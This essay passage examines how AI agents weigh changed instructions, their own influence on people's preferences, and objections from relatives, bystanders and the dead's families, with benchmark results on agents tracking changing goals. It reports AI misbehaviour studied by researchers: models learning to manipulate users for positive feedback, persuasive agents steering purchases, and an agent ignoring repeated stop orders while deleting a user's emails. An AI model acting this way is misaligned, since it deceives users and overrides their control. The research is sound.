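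Ruth's answer settles the matter. If she says no, the agent should let the policy lapse, even if it had put the odds of renewal at 90%. It should first tell her when the cover ends if she may not know. Weighing her "no" against its own forecast would repeat the error of fully updated deference.

The agent can also use its predictions to get its principal's decisions in advance. Earp and colleagues report that Ballantyne and Style suggested having a predictor draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, so that she can correct and approve it. Ellis and Huang's results support doing the same for other instructions, since people struggled to describe their preferences and Claude could describe them fairly well from 13 choices. Ruth's agent might notice that she pays the vet the same day but questions every bill from the plumber, and propose a standing instruction to handle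 their bills that way. She can approve it, or explain that she questioned the plumber's bills only because he kept charging her for a neighbor's boiler.

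## What if the agent helped to change the person's mind?

Ruth's approval of a standing instruction that her agent drafted may not settle whether the agent should honor it. The agent chose the wording and when to ask, and after three years of daily conversation it may have helped to shape what she now wants. It may equally have helped to cause an objection, or her failure to object.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. So far this is the same problem as Ruth's. But suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned to do this by soothing her worries about her health. Her new request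 is sincere and she is satisfied, but the assistant caused her to change her mind.

### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers often model an AI system's choices as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, and let the system's actions change it. They call the result a *dynamic reward Markov decision process* and write it as M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

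- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states Alice can be in. A single one, θ, includes everything that affects her judgments, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of Alice, given both present states and the agent's action.
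- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score Alice gives to a step when she judges it from cognitive state θ.

Because T covers Alice as well as the world, what the agent does today affects how she will judge it tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best according to every reward function she could come to have. Someone then has to choose which of those reward functions to use when comparing plans.

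### Two evenings with Alice

A small example with invented numbers shows how much that choice matters. Each evening, the agent can either order a salad, as Alice instructed, or tell her that her worries are exaggerated and order a burger. Alice starts out worried and stays that way until the first burger evening, which makes her relaxed from then on. Worried Alice gives a salad evening 3 points and a burger evening −4, while relaxed Alice gives them −2 and 12.

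| Plan for the two evenings | Judged by her initial preferences | Judged by her final preferences | Judged by those she holds each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, salad | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Salad, burger | 3 − 4 = −1 | −2 + 12 = 10 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Burger, salad | −4 + 3 = −1 | 12 − 2 = 10 | −4 − 2 = −6 |
| Burger, burger | −4 − 4 = −8 | 12 + 12 = 24 | −4 + 12 = 8 |

The agent should order two salads if it goes by her initial preferences and two burgers if it goes by her final ones. It should also order two burgers if it goes by the preferences she holds each evening, though only by 8 points to 6.

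The last method sounds fairest, since each Alice judges the evening she lives through. But it rewards the agent for making Alice a more generous judge. It also assumes that a point from worried Alice is worth the same as a point from relaxed Alice, which is disputed.

More time makes the problem worse. If relaxed Alice gave burgers 9 points instead of 12, salads would win 6 to 5 over two evenings, but burgers would win 14 to 9 over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the changed person's average score can be higher than any the unchanged person would give, the best plan over a long enough period is to change her.

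Some common training methods resemble these ways of scoring. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time uses the preferences people have at each moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers is closer to using their final preferences, because they rate an answer after it has affected them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that models trained on user feedback could learn to manipulate users into giving positive feedback, and that standard evaluations might not detect this.

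### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences an AI system should serve.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
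| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which are correct |
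| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become, none of whom may prefer inaction | Often allows only inaction |

An agent that serves Alice's initial preferences gains nothing by changing how she will score it later, but serving them isn't always safe. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. If somebody had manipulated Derek before the agent arrived, the agent would preserve the effects of that manipulation.

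Some of the eight notions reward influence that the person would have good reason to reject. The others avoid this by being so cautious that they also rule out useful change.

Two more cases suggest that no formula of this kind can avoid both failures. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a believer he would want them all the time. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same numbers. The system earns 10 points for each step on which it leaves the person alone, loses 100 the first time it pushes, and gains 100 for each push after that. If each step is scored by the preferences the person holds at that moment, leaving them alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 points to 0, but pushing scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. Many people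 would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only these numbers must treat them the same way. ParetoUD leaves both alone, so Diana never gets the nudges she would have been glad of.

The obvious difference between Bob and Diana is that Bob would come to believe false things, while Diana would find out what exercise feels like. So it matters how a preference changed, as well as what it changed from and to.

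### Learning and genuine changes of value

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes genuine changes in a person's values from changes that come from learning. Suppose Ruth set her $5,000 limit because she believed that her bank never refunds fraud victims. If she raises the limit after learning that it does, she still cares about the same things. An agent can handle such cases by serving her *informed preferences*, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts. It could also serve the preferences she would reach by thinking harder.

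Now suppose a close friend dies, and Ruth decides she would rather travel while she can than protect every dollar. She had all the facts about her money both before and after her friend's death, so asking what an informed Ruth would want gives two answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other changes of this kind, such as slow drift, a deliberate choice of a new way of life, and adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment.

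If the agent served the person's current preferences, it would have a reason to change them. It could instead combine her preferences from different times, but someone would have to decide how much weight each time gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. Such an assistant lets a person's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, but doesn't manipulate or restrict them.

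This explains why the agent shouldn't steer Ruth back to caution after her friend's death. It doesn't specify when encouragement becomes manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society as a whole to set the standards for assistants.

### Limiting how much an agent may influence people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to make such standards precise. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always passes its test. They also think it is unrealistic to ask AI systems not to influence people at all. An agent should improve a person's wellbeing as best it can estimate it, but only within limits on how it changes her. They propose five:

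1. *Inner coherence*: it should not set her immediate wants, goals, identity and values against each other.
2. *Reflective endorsement*: she should not regret the course of events when she looks back at the end.
3. *Bounded influence*: her preferences may move only so far from where they would have gone under some baseline, both at each step and in total.
4. *Epistemic integrity*: the agent should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
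5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the agent is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The burger plan easily passes the second test, because relaxed Alice has no regrets. Relying on final preferences has the same weakness. The agent fails the fourth test if it told her something false about her health. But if it says nothing false, stops mentioning her health, and shows her a picture of a burger every evening at six, it might stay within the limit on each step. The main remaining barrier would then be the limit on total influence.

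Kanwal and Tran don't say how large that limit should be, how to measure a change in preferences or which baseline to use. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change course. The proposal is more useful as a list of things to check than as a finished rule, and the fourth item is the easiest to check.

### Do AI assistants change what people want?

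An AI agent can influence what a person chooses, even in a single conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one. With an AI agent that merely listed them first, 27% did. When the researchers told the agent to persuade people, the figure rose to 61%, and only 22% of these people noticed any bias. Labeling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered the share choosing one only to 56%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

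Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive agent, so most people who had kept their book still kept it.

This could mean that they liked the books the agent had promoted, though the alternative was a dollar, not the book they would have chosen without the agent. The figures also include people who had picked a book nobody promoted. A person can be content with her choice, and stand by it after learning everything, even if a different conversation would have left her equally content with something else.

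Values may be open to influence too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. On average, the higher ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later, while the lower ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed in this way barely changed. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle even without a chatbot pushing them there, but Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this drift as the explanation. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

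An agent can also change people's preferences without anyone telling it to persuade them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Some people who had asked for a human also came to prefer an AI after talking to one.

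In a 28-day trial with 981 people, run with OpenAI, the share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 32% to 43% among those assigned personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned impersonal ones. The share who would talk to a human fell from 83% to 72% in the personal group. Some of this shift looks like learning, because people in short experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected. The trial can't show whether participants also came to care less about human company.

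People may even give higher ratings to conversations that serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or take over decisions that should reflect those beliefs or values. Severe cases were rare. For instance, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got higher approval than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

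### When consent and objections deserve less weight

An agent shouldn't discount a change of mind merely because the agent helped cause it. If it correctly tells Ruth that her bank refunds victims of fraud, and she raises her limit, her decision deserves more weight than before, because she now has a true and relevant fact that she can check for herself.

Ruth's consent is weaker evidence that a change suits her if the agent has made her likely to agree either way. Suppose that when the agent asks neutrally, she agrees to 90% of the changes she would still want after thinking them over and to 20% of those she wouldn't. If the agent considers the two equally likely beforehand, her "yes" raises the chance that she would still want the change from 50% to 82%. But if the agent first spends a week pointing out how inconvenient her limit is, she might agree to 60% of the changes she wouldn't want,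 and still to 90% of those she would. Her "yes" then raises the chance only to 60%. Her silence is also weaker evidence of approval if the agent reports its payments on page nine of a weekly summary, where she may miss them.

The discount should be largest when the agent said something false, hid a purpose, or kept pressing after Ruth had answered, and when the agent's developer or a sponsor gains from the change. Unlike a stranger who pressures Ruth over the phone, the agent also decides how much her answer counts, so it has good reason to keep a record of what it told her before she changed an instruction. Somebody else can then check that record.

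None of this entitles the agent to overrule her. If it has influenced her improperly, it should correct anything false, remind her of the reason she gave for the rule, tell her who gains from the change, and ask again. If she still wants the change, the agent should make it. The book experiment suggests that such disclosure reverses few choices, so it is far better for the agent not to campaign against her instructions at all.

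The agent should treat an objection that would lift one of the person's protections, such as Alice's request for a burger, the same way it treats consent. An order to stop is different, because Ruth must be able to halt the agent even when her order rests on a mistake. Suppose the agent misreads Ruth's balance and tells her that she is nearly broke, so she orders it to stop all payments. The agent should stop even though its own error led to the order, then give her the correct balance and ask whether she wants to resume payments.

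## What weight do objections from relatives and other affected people carry?

Ruth can order her agent to stop, but her son and the builder can't, because neither is its principal. The agent still has reasons to listen to them. An outsider's objection may be *evidence* about the principal, as when the son writes that his mother would no longer want her $5,000 limit. Or it may be the objector's own *claim*, as when the builder writes that Ruth owes him for the porch.

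The agent can tell them apart by supposing that a clear-headed and well-informed Ruth confirms her instruction tomorrow. The son's objection would then no longer apply, since he was only reporting what he thought she wanted, but the builder would still be owed $8,000.

Many objections combine evidence about what the principal wants with a claim of the objector's own. Suppose Ruth has told her agent to have her piano delivered to a school in June, and her niece writes, "She'd never let it go, and anyway she promised it to me." Anyone who knows Ruth could say she'd never let the piano go, and the value of that remark depends on how well they know her. The niece's own claim to the piano depends on whether Ruth promised it to her. If Ruth replies that she does want the school to have it, she has answered the remark about her wishes but not the claim about the promise.

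### How much say do people want their relatives to have?

Relatives are wrong about a patient's wishes about a third of the time, perhaps partly because their own preferences influence them. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* describes a study in which people recommended care for patients who had left no instructions. For patients with dementia, 51% of those who would want their own lives extended despite disability recommended life-extending care, compared with 11% of those who would want only comfort care for themselves. Ruth's son may likewise be objecting because he dislikes spending limits himself.

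But accuracy matters less if the principal wants her relatives to have a say even when they depart from her instructions. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directive Followed?*, Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if they thought it best for the patient. Of the patients, 39% chose no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot, and 31% complete leeway.

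Other studies found more support for leeway. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, used data from five American teaching hospitals. Patients said whether, if they lost capacity, they would want their own stated preference about resuscitation followed or would want their family and physician to decide. Of 513 older patients, 71% preferred to leave the decision to family and physician, as did 78% of 646 seriously ill patients. The question combined relatives with a doctor, so we can't tell whether these patients would have trusted their relatives alone.

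People might give such answers without much thought. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, tested this with 503 people aged 50 or over. The participants said whether they would want to take part in four imaginary dementia studies after losing capacity. The least risky involved a spinal tap, and the riskiest was an early trial of gene transfer by brain surgery. Depending on the study, 57% to 71% would give a close relative leeway to go against their answer. Some participants were then invited to a day of lectures and discussion, which left their willingness to give leeway unchanged or increased it. A month later, 71% of this group would give leeway even for the gene transfer trial.

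Supporters of leeway mostly expected their relatives to have information that nobody had yet. Opponents tended to see any departure from their instructions as a violation of their rights, whatever the relatives knew. One wrote that "the choices I make about my fate are mine". Only 36% to 43% of people who had refused to join a study would let a relative overrule them, compared with 74% to 81% of those who had agreed to join. This fits the stronger protection that medicine gives to refusals.

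Even supporters rarely wanted to hand over the whole decision. Most of them chose "some leeway", which Kim and colleagues did not define, and at most 16% of participants chose "complete leeway" for any study. Relatives may not know how much leeway the patient wants them to have. In *Micromanaging Death*, Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005) interviewed 337 outpatients aged 65 or over and their surrogates. Very few patients wanted to specify treatments and have everyone follow those instructions without exception. On average, patients wanted their surrogates to have more leeway than the surrogates thought they should have.

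A small study of care-home residents, *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning*, found the opposite balance. Of 44 residents, 21 wanted family and friends to follow their directives exactly, and nine were uncertain. Ten were comfortable with deviations, especially if following the directive would cause their relatives undue burden or suffering.

The percentages aren't comparable, because the researchers asked about different decisions in different words. But every study found a sizable minority who disagreed with the majority, so any default will be wrong for many people. In the dialysis study, doctors who treated every directive as strict would have given 61% of patients less flexibility than they wanted, while doctors who let surrogates decide freely would have ignored the 39% who wanted no flexibility.

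The obvious remedy is to ask patients in advance how much leeway their relatives should have. According to *A review of paper-based advance care planning aids*, six of the fifteen aids it examined let patients record this. One sample statement reads, "I want my loved ones to do exactly what I've said". Another tells relatives to do whatever brings them peace, even if it goes against the patient's words. A patient who chooses the second statement lets her relatives' own feelings count, which they otherwise might not.

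Ruth could do the same by telling her agent, "If I lose capacity, my son may approve payments of up to $10,000 for repairs to the house." If he later approved a new roof for $9,000, paying for it would follow her earlier instruction rather than override it. Without such an instruction, his approval would only be evidence of what she wants.

### When families refuse organ donation

A registered organ donor has left a clear instruction, but nobody can ask her to confirm it once she is dying or dead. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 2006. Under the act, an adult's registration is enough by itself to authorize donation, and her relatives can't revoke the gift after her death unless she indicated that they could.

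In England, a registered decision also counts as legal consent, and relatives have no legal right to veto it, but staff generally don't go ahead if the family firmly refuses. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs the British donor register, counted 167 families who overruled a relative's registered or expressed decision to donate in the year to March 2026. Another 602 families refused where the law presumed consent because the person had recorded no decision. They made up 55% of the families in this position. When families knew that their relative had wanted to donate, almost 90% agreed.

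NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) covers the year before in more detail. In that year, 175 families overruled an expressed decision to donate, about 14% of those asked to support one. The rate was 6% when doctors had confirmed brain death and 18% when donation would follow the withdrawal of treatment. In the second situation, the family has to wait for the patient's heart to stop, which may not happen soon enough for donation.

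The audit also lists the main reason that each of 1,198 families gave for refusing. These include families whose relative had left no decision or had opted out, so they don't show why families overrule registered donors in particular. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for refusing | Families | Evidence or claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had said she didn't want to donate | 243 | Evidence |
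| The process would take too long | 187 | Mostly the family's own claim |
| They weren't sure she would have agreed | 144 | Evidence, but weak |
| She had suffered enough | 108 | Could be either |
| They didn't want surgery to the body | 107 | Mostly the family's own claim |
| Donation was against their religious or cultural beliefs | 85 | Could be either |

The distinction matters most when the patient is a registered donor. If her husband says she changed her mind in March after talking to her priest, that is evidence she withdrew her consent, and the doctors should take it very seriously. If he says only that he was never sure she would have agreed, her registration is better evidence than his doubt. If he objects because he can't bear to wait another twelve hours, he isn't disputing what she wanted.

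His distress matters because he has to live with the memory of her death, whereas she won't experience the operation. Doctors also need relatives to describe the donor's medical history, and a public fight over a body could frighten other people off the register. But honoring his objection also harms people waiting for organs, who can't object because they never learn that a particular donor existed. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 434 patients died while waiting that year and that the average donor gives three organs, so the 167 refusals may have meant about 500 fewer organs for transplant.

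The American rule therefore seems better as a default. The husband's distress is a reason to change how the donation happens, for example by shortening the wait or letting him stay with her longer, but it isn't enough to cancel her decision. Anyone who would rather spare her family this distress can say so when she registers.

### When an instruction would wrong somebody else

Organ donors decide about their own bodies, and most of Ruth's instructions concern her own money. But an earlier instruction loses much of its authority when it concerns something that belongs to someone else.

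Suppose Ruth tells her human bookkeeper to fetch her wheelbarrow from the builder's yard, but the wheelbarrow turns out to belong to the builder. Under the *Restatement*, the bookkeeper can be liable to the builder even though he followed her orders and honestly thought the wheelbarrow was hers. The rule makes sense because a principal can't give her agent a permission she doesn't have. Ruth can waive a rule that protects only herself, but she can't waive the builder's rights, either now or in an earlier instruction.

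The agent may still take some actions that leave someone worse off. When it bargains over the car, the dealer loses each dollar Ruth saves, but he was never entitled to a higher price. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. So Claude could keep Ruth's maximum price to itself, but it shouldn't invent a cheaper offer from another dealer.

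Anthropic compares a company that builds a product on Claude to an employer. Like a new employee, Claude should follow the company's reasonable instructions even without a stated reason, unless they involve a serious ethical violation, such as breaking the law or seriously harming others. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. An airline can tell Claude not to discuss the weather and give no reason. But no business reason would justify an instruction to assure stranded passengers that they have no right to a refund when they do.

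OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec likewise calls for agents to weigh the side effects of their actions and restricts what models may reveal about private individuals. Both companies' rules limit what an agent may do to outsiders on its principal's behalf, but they don't give outsiders command over the agent.

An agent usually can't verify an outsider's claim, so its response should depend on what the outsider is asking for. Suppose Ruth's agent phones her brother at six every morning to remind him to take his pills. One morning a stranger answers, says the number is now his, and asks for the calls to stop. The agent should stop calling that number at once and tell Ruth, who can find her brother's new one. If the stranger was lying, the brother may miss a pill before Ruth sorts it out, so the agent has to tell her quickly. If Ruth answers that it should keep calling the old number anyway, it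 should refuse, because the stranger's objection doesn't depend on what Ruth wants.

The builder is asking for money, so a false claim would cost Ruth much more. The agent shouldn't pay him on his word alone, since a debt doesn't give him authority over her agent. It should promptly pass his message to Ruth, along with any invoice or record of the work. It also shouldn't put him off by writing that the payment is on its way. If Ruth disputes the bill, she and the builder can settle it themselves or in court, and the agent doesn't have to decide who is right.

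### Messages from a dead parent

The conflict is harder to resolve when the principal has died and the instruction concerns his family. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes a hypothetical company called Stay that sells AI simulations of the dead. An elderly father secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription, hoping that a simulation of him will comfort his adult children and let his grandchildren get to know him. The simulation starts contacting the family after he dies. One of his children ignores it and receives a stream of emails in their father's voice. Another talks to it but becomes exhausted and feels guilty about what will happen to it. They can't have it suspended because that would break the contract their father signed.

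The father's wishes deserve some respect because he made a considered decision while he had capacity, used his own money and personal data, and meant well. People often honor the plans of the dead, even some that inconvenience the living. The grandchildren might value the simulation in ten years, and if the company deleted it after one angry email from his grieving daughter, the family could never get it back.

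Still, his children should be able to stop the messages. A will, the usual comparison, covers property rather than people's attention, and an heir can turn down an inheritance. The father had no more right to his children's attention after death than while he was alive, when any of them could have stopped answering the phone. His contract with the company doesn't bind the children, who never signed it.

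Suppose the daughter writes, "Dad would never have wanted to upset us." That is evidence of what he wanted, and the company might answer it with a form on which he had ticked "keep writing even if they ask you to stop". But if she writes, "I don't want these emails," the form is irrelevant because, however clearly he expressed his wish, it was about what should happen to her.

The daughter's refusal applies only to her, so she isn't entitled to delete the simulation if her brother still wants to talk to it, and he can't make her keep receiving its messages. The company could stop contacting her and leave the simulation inactive until someone else chooses to open it. That would preserve most of what the father wanted, except his hope that all his children would welcome it.

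Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would require consent from both the person a simulation imitates and the people who will interact with it, which would prevent much of this. They also recommend ways for users to opt out and dignified procedures for retiring a simulation, which might help the child who feels guilty about abandoning it. Asking the children first would spoil the father's surprise, but it would let him learn while he was alive that one of them didn't want it. They would still need a way out later, because someone who agrees in the week of the funeral may find the messages unbearable by Christmas. Her earlier consent shouldn't bind her for the remaining nineteen years.

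### People who never dealt with the agent

The children know that a simulation of their father exists, but many people affected by an AI agent don't know about the agent. In March 2026, thirty experts met in Valencia to discuss the security and privacy of AI agents. In the meeting's report, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) ask whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never interacted with it. They leave the question open, though they think that agents acting for several people at once will need some procedure for group consent.

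Asking every bystander about everything wouldn't work. Jenkins and colleagues point out that constant cookie consent requests have taught people to click without reading, and they expect the same if agents ask their users to approve every step. Bystanders would have it worse because they would also get requests from other people's agents. For example, a mail carrier who passes two hundred doorbell cameras a day can't negotiate over each one.

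A more workable rule is that the agent needs a bystander's consent whenever its principal would need that consent to do the same thing herself. Ruth doesn't need anyone's permission to book the last table at a restaurant, so neither does her agent, even though somebody else will go without. But suppose she has told it to record all her phone calls so it can take notes. California and some other American states require everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded. If her plumber calls from California and says he doesn't want to be recorded, the agent should stop recording, despite Ruth's instruction. But he can't forbid Ruth to remember what he told her, or to have the agent write down her own summary after the call.

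This rule may be too permissive when an agent can easily do what a person would rarely bother to do. Ruth might hold tables at two restaurants while she decides, and the restaurants can tolerate that. If her agent holds tables at thirty restaurants every Friday and cancels twenty-nine an hour before dinner, the restaurants and the people they turned away would have good reason to object, even though Ruth could do the same by phone.

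## What do AI agents do when their instructions change?

An agent can't weigh an objection against an earlier instruction unless it takes in both. The agent that deleted Meta director Summer Yue's emails in February 2026 took in neither. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, but added, "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so big that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

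At 6:00 p.m., Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked her agent what it was doing. By 6:03 she had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it was still running commands to clear out her old mail. It later wrote to her, "I violated it. You're right to be upset" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake", because she had tested the agent only on a small practice inbox before giving it her real one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

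She told the agent to leave the emails alone in both her earlier instruction and her later messages, so it had no conflict between them to resolve. Compaction explains how the agent lost the instruction, but not why her stop messages had no effect. In researchers' tests, some models have also kept working after receiving an order to shut down.

### Requirements that change during a conversation

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test that measures how often agents lose track of what someone wants. It takes tasks whose answers could already be graded, such as coding, math problems and database queries, and spreads each one over a conversation in which a simulated user keeps changing her requirements.

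At any point in the conversation, the requirements in force form a set, Gₜ. Each change is one of three edits:

- Add(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ \ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

Suppose Ruth is planning an outing and wants to know what the tickets will cost.

| Ruth's message | Edit | Requirements now in force | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do 12 tickets at $8 cost?" | None yet | 12 tickets, $8 each | $96.00 |
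| "I have a coupon for 10% off" | Add | 12 tickets, $8 each, 10% off | $86.40 |
| "Make it 9 tickets" | Replace | 9 tickets, $8 each, 10% off | $64.80 |
| "The coupon has expired, forget it" | Delete | 9 tickets, $8 each | $72.00 |

At the end, the simulated user asks for the answer without repeating what she now wants. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. An answer of $64.80 probably means the agent is still applying the coupon, and $96 probably means it is still counting 12 tickets.

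Eight models attempted the same 125 tasks, first with all the final requirements in a single message and then in conversations with progressively more changes. The table shows the share of tasks each model got fully right.

| Model | Single message | Few changes | More changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
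| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 24% | 23% |

The first column understates the models' ability. In 42 of the 125 tasks, the model has to describe data or write a summary, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on any of these, even from a single message. Its 63% comes from solving 79 of the other 83 tasks. In the conversations with the most changes, where the user changed her mind a few times, it solved only 33 of those 83. All eight models have successors, which may do better.

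Long conversations are hard for models even when the instructions stay the same, so the researchers also ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B. In the control, the user gives all her requirements in the first message and spends the remaining turns confirming that nothing has changed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that includes partial credit, the model scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in long conversations without changes, and 0.469 in equally long conversations with changes. The extra turns account for only about a seventh of the loss. On math problems, however, the model's score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation, so the changes did not lower the score further.

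An agent can fail a task without obeying an old instruction. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that agents often dropped a requirement after the user deleted it. In tasks that required operating software, a common mistake was to accept a new value but put it in the wrong place, as if Ruth's agent had ordered 8 tickets at $9.

One remedy is to keep a list of the requirements in force. The researchers built a system, StateForge, in which a second model updates such a list after every message and removes any conclusions that depended on a withdrawn requirement. In a separate comparison, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 the model reached with a single message. The old conversation therefore seems to interfere even when the model has been told exactly what the user now wants. The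 details of the list may not matter much, since an ordinary recap of the conversation, produced with the same amount of compute, did about as well as StateForge.

The user can also give the recap. In another 100 tasks, set in simulated delivery, shop and travel services, the agent's score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user changed her instructions, but the loss disappeared when she closed by restating everything she wanted. Ruth would be wise to end with "so that's nine tickets, no coupon".

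### Goals that change during a web task

In IntentFlux, the agent mostly answers at the end, after all the changes. An agent that is already working has a harder job, because it may have to undo or redo something. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 tasks on websites. In one task, a user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston. After seeing some options, she adds that she wants no overnight flights. Later she says an overnight flight is fine if the daytime ones cost over $150 more, and finally that she wants only nonstop flights.

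The first and last of these changes add a requirement. The middle one replaces an earlier preference only if a condition holds, so the agent has to check the prices to know which preference applies. In other tasks, the user replaces one preference with another unconditionally. Each change arrives when the agent reaches a set stage of the task, such as finishing its first search, so that fast and slow agents receive it at comparable points.

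| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average share of requirements met | Appropriate response right after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60.4% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 59.8% | 68.8% |

DeepSeek's model also helped to build the tasks and graded all five models, including itself, so its narrow lead over Gemini means little.

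The last column measures responsiveness. After each change, the grader looked at the agent's next few actions and judged whether they fit the new goal. The five models have similar responsiveness scores but differ widely in how many tasks they completed. Responding well at first did little to ensure a good result. Gemini eventually met 72% of the requirements a change introduced when its first response was appropriate, and 70% when it wasn't. The difference was largest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 59% and 47%. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose the more expensive one.

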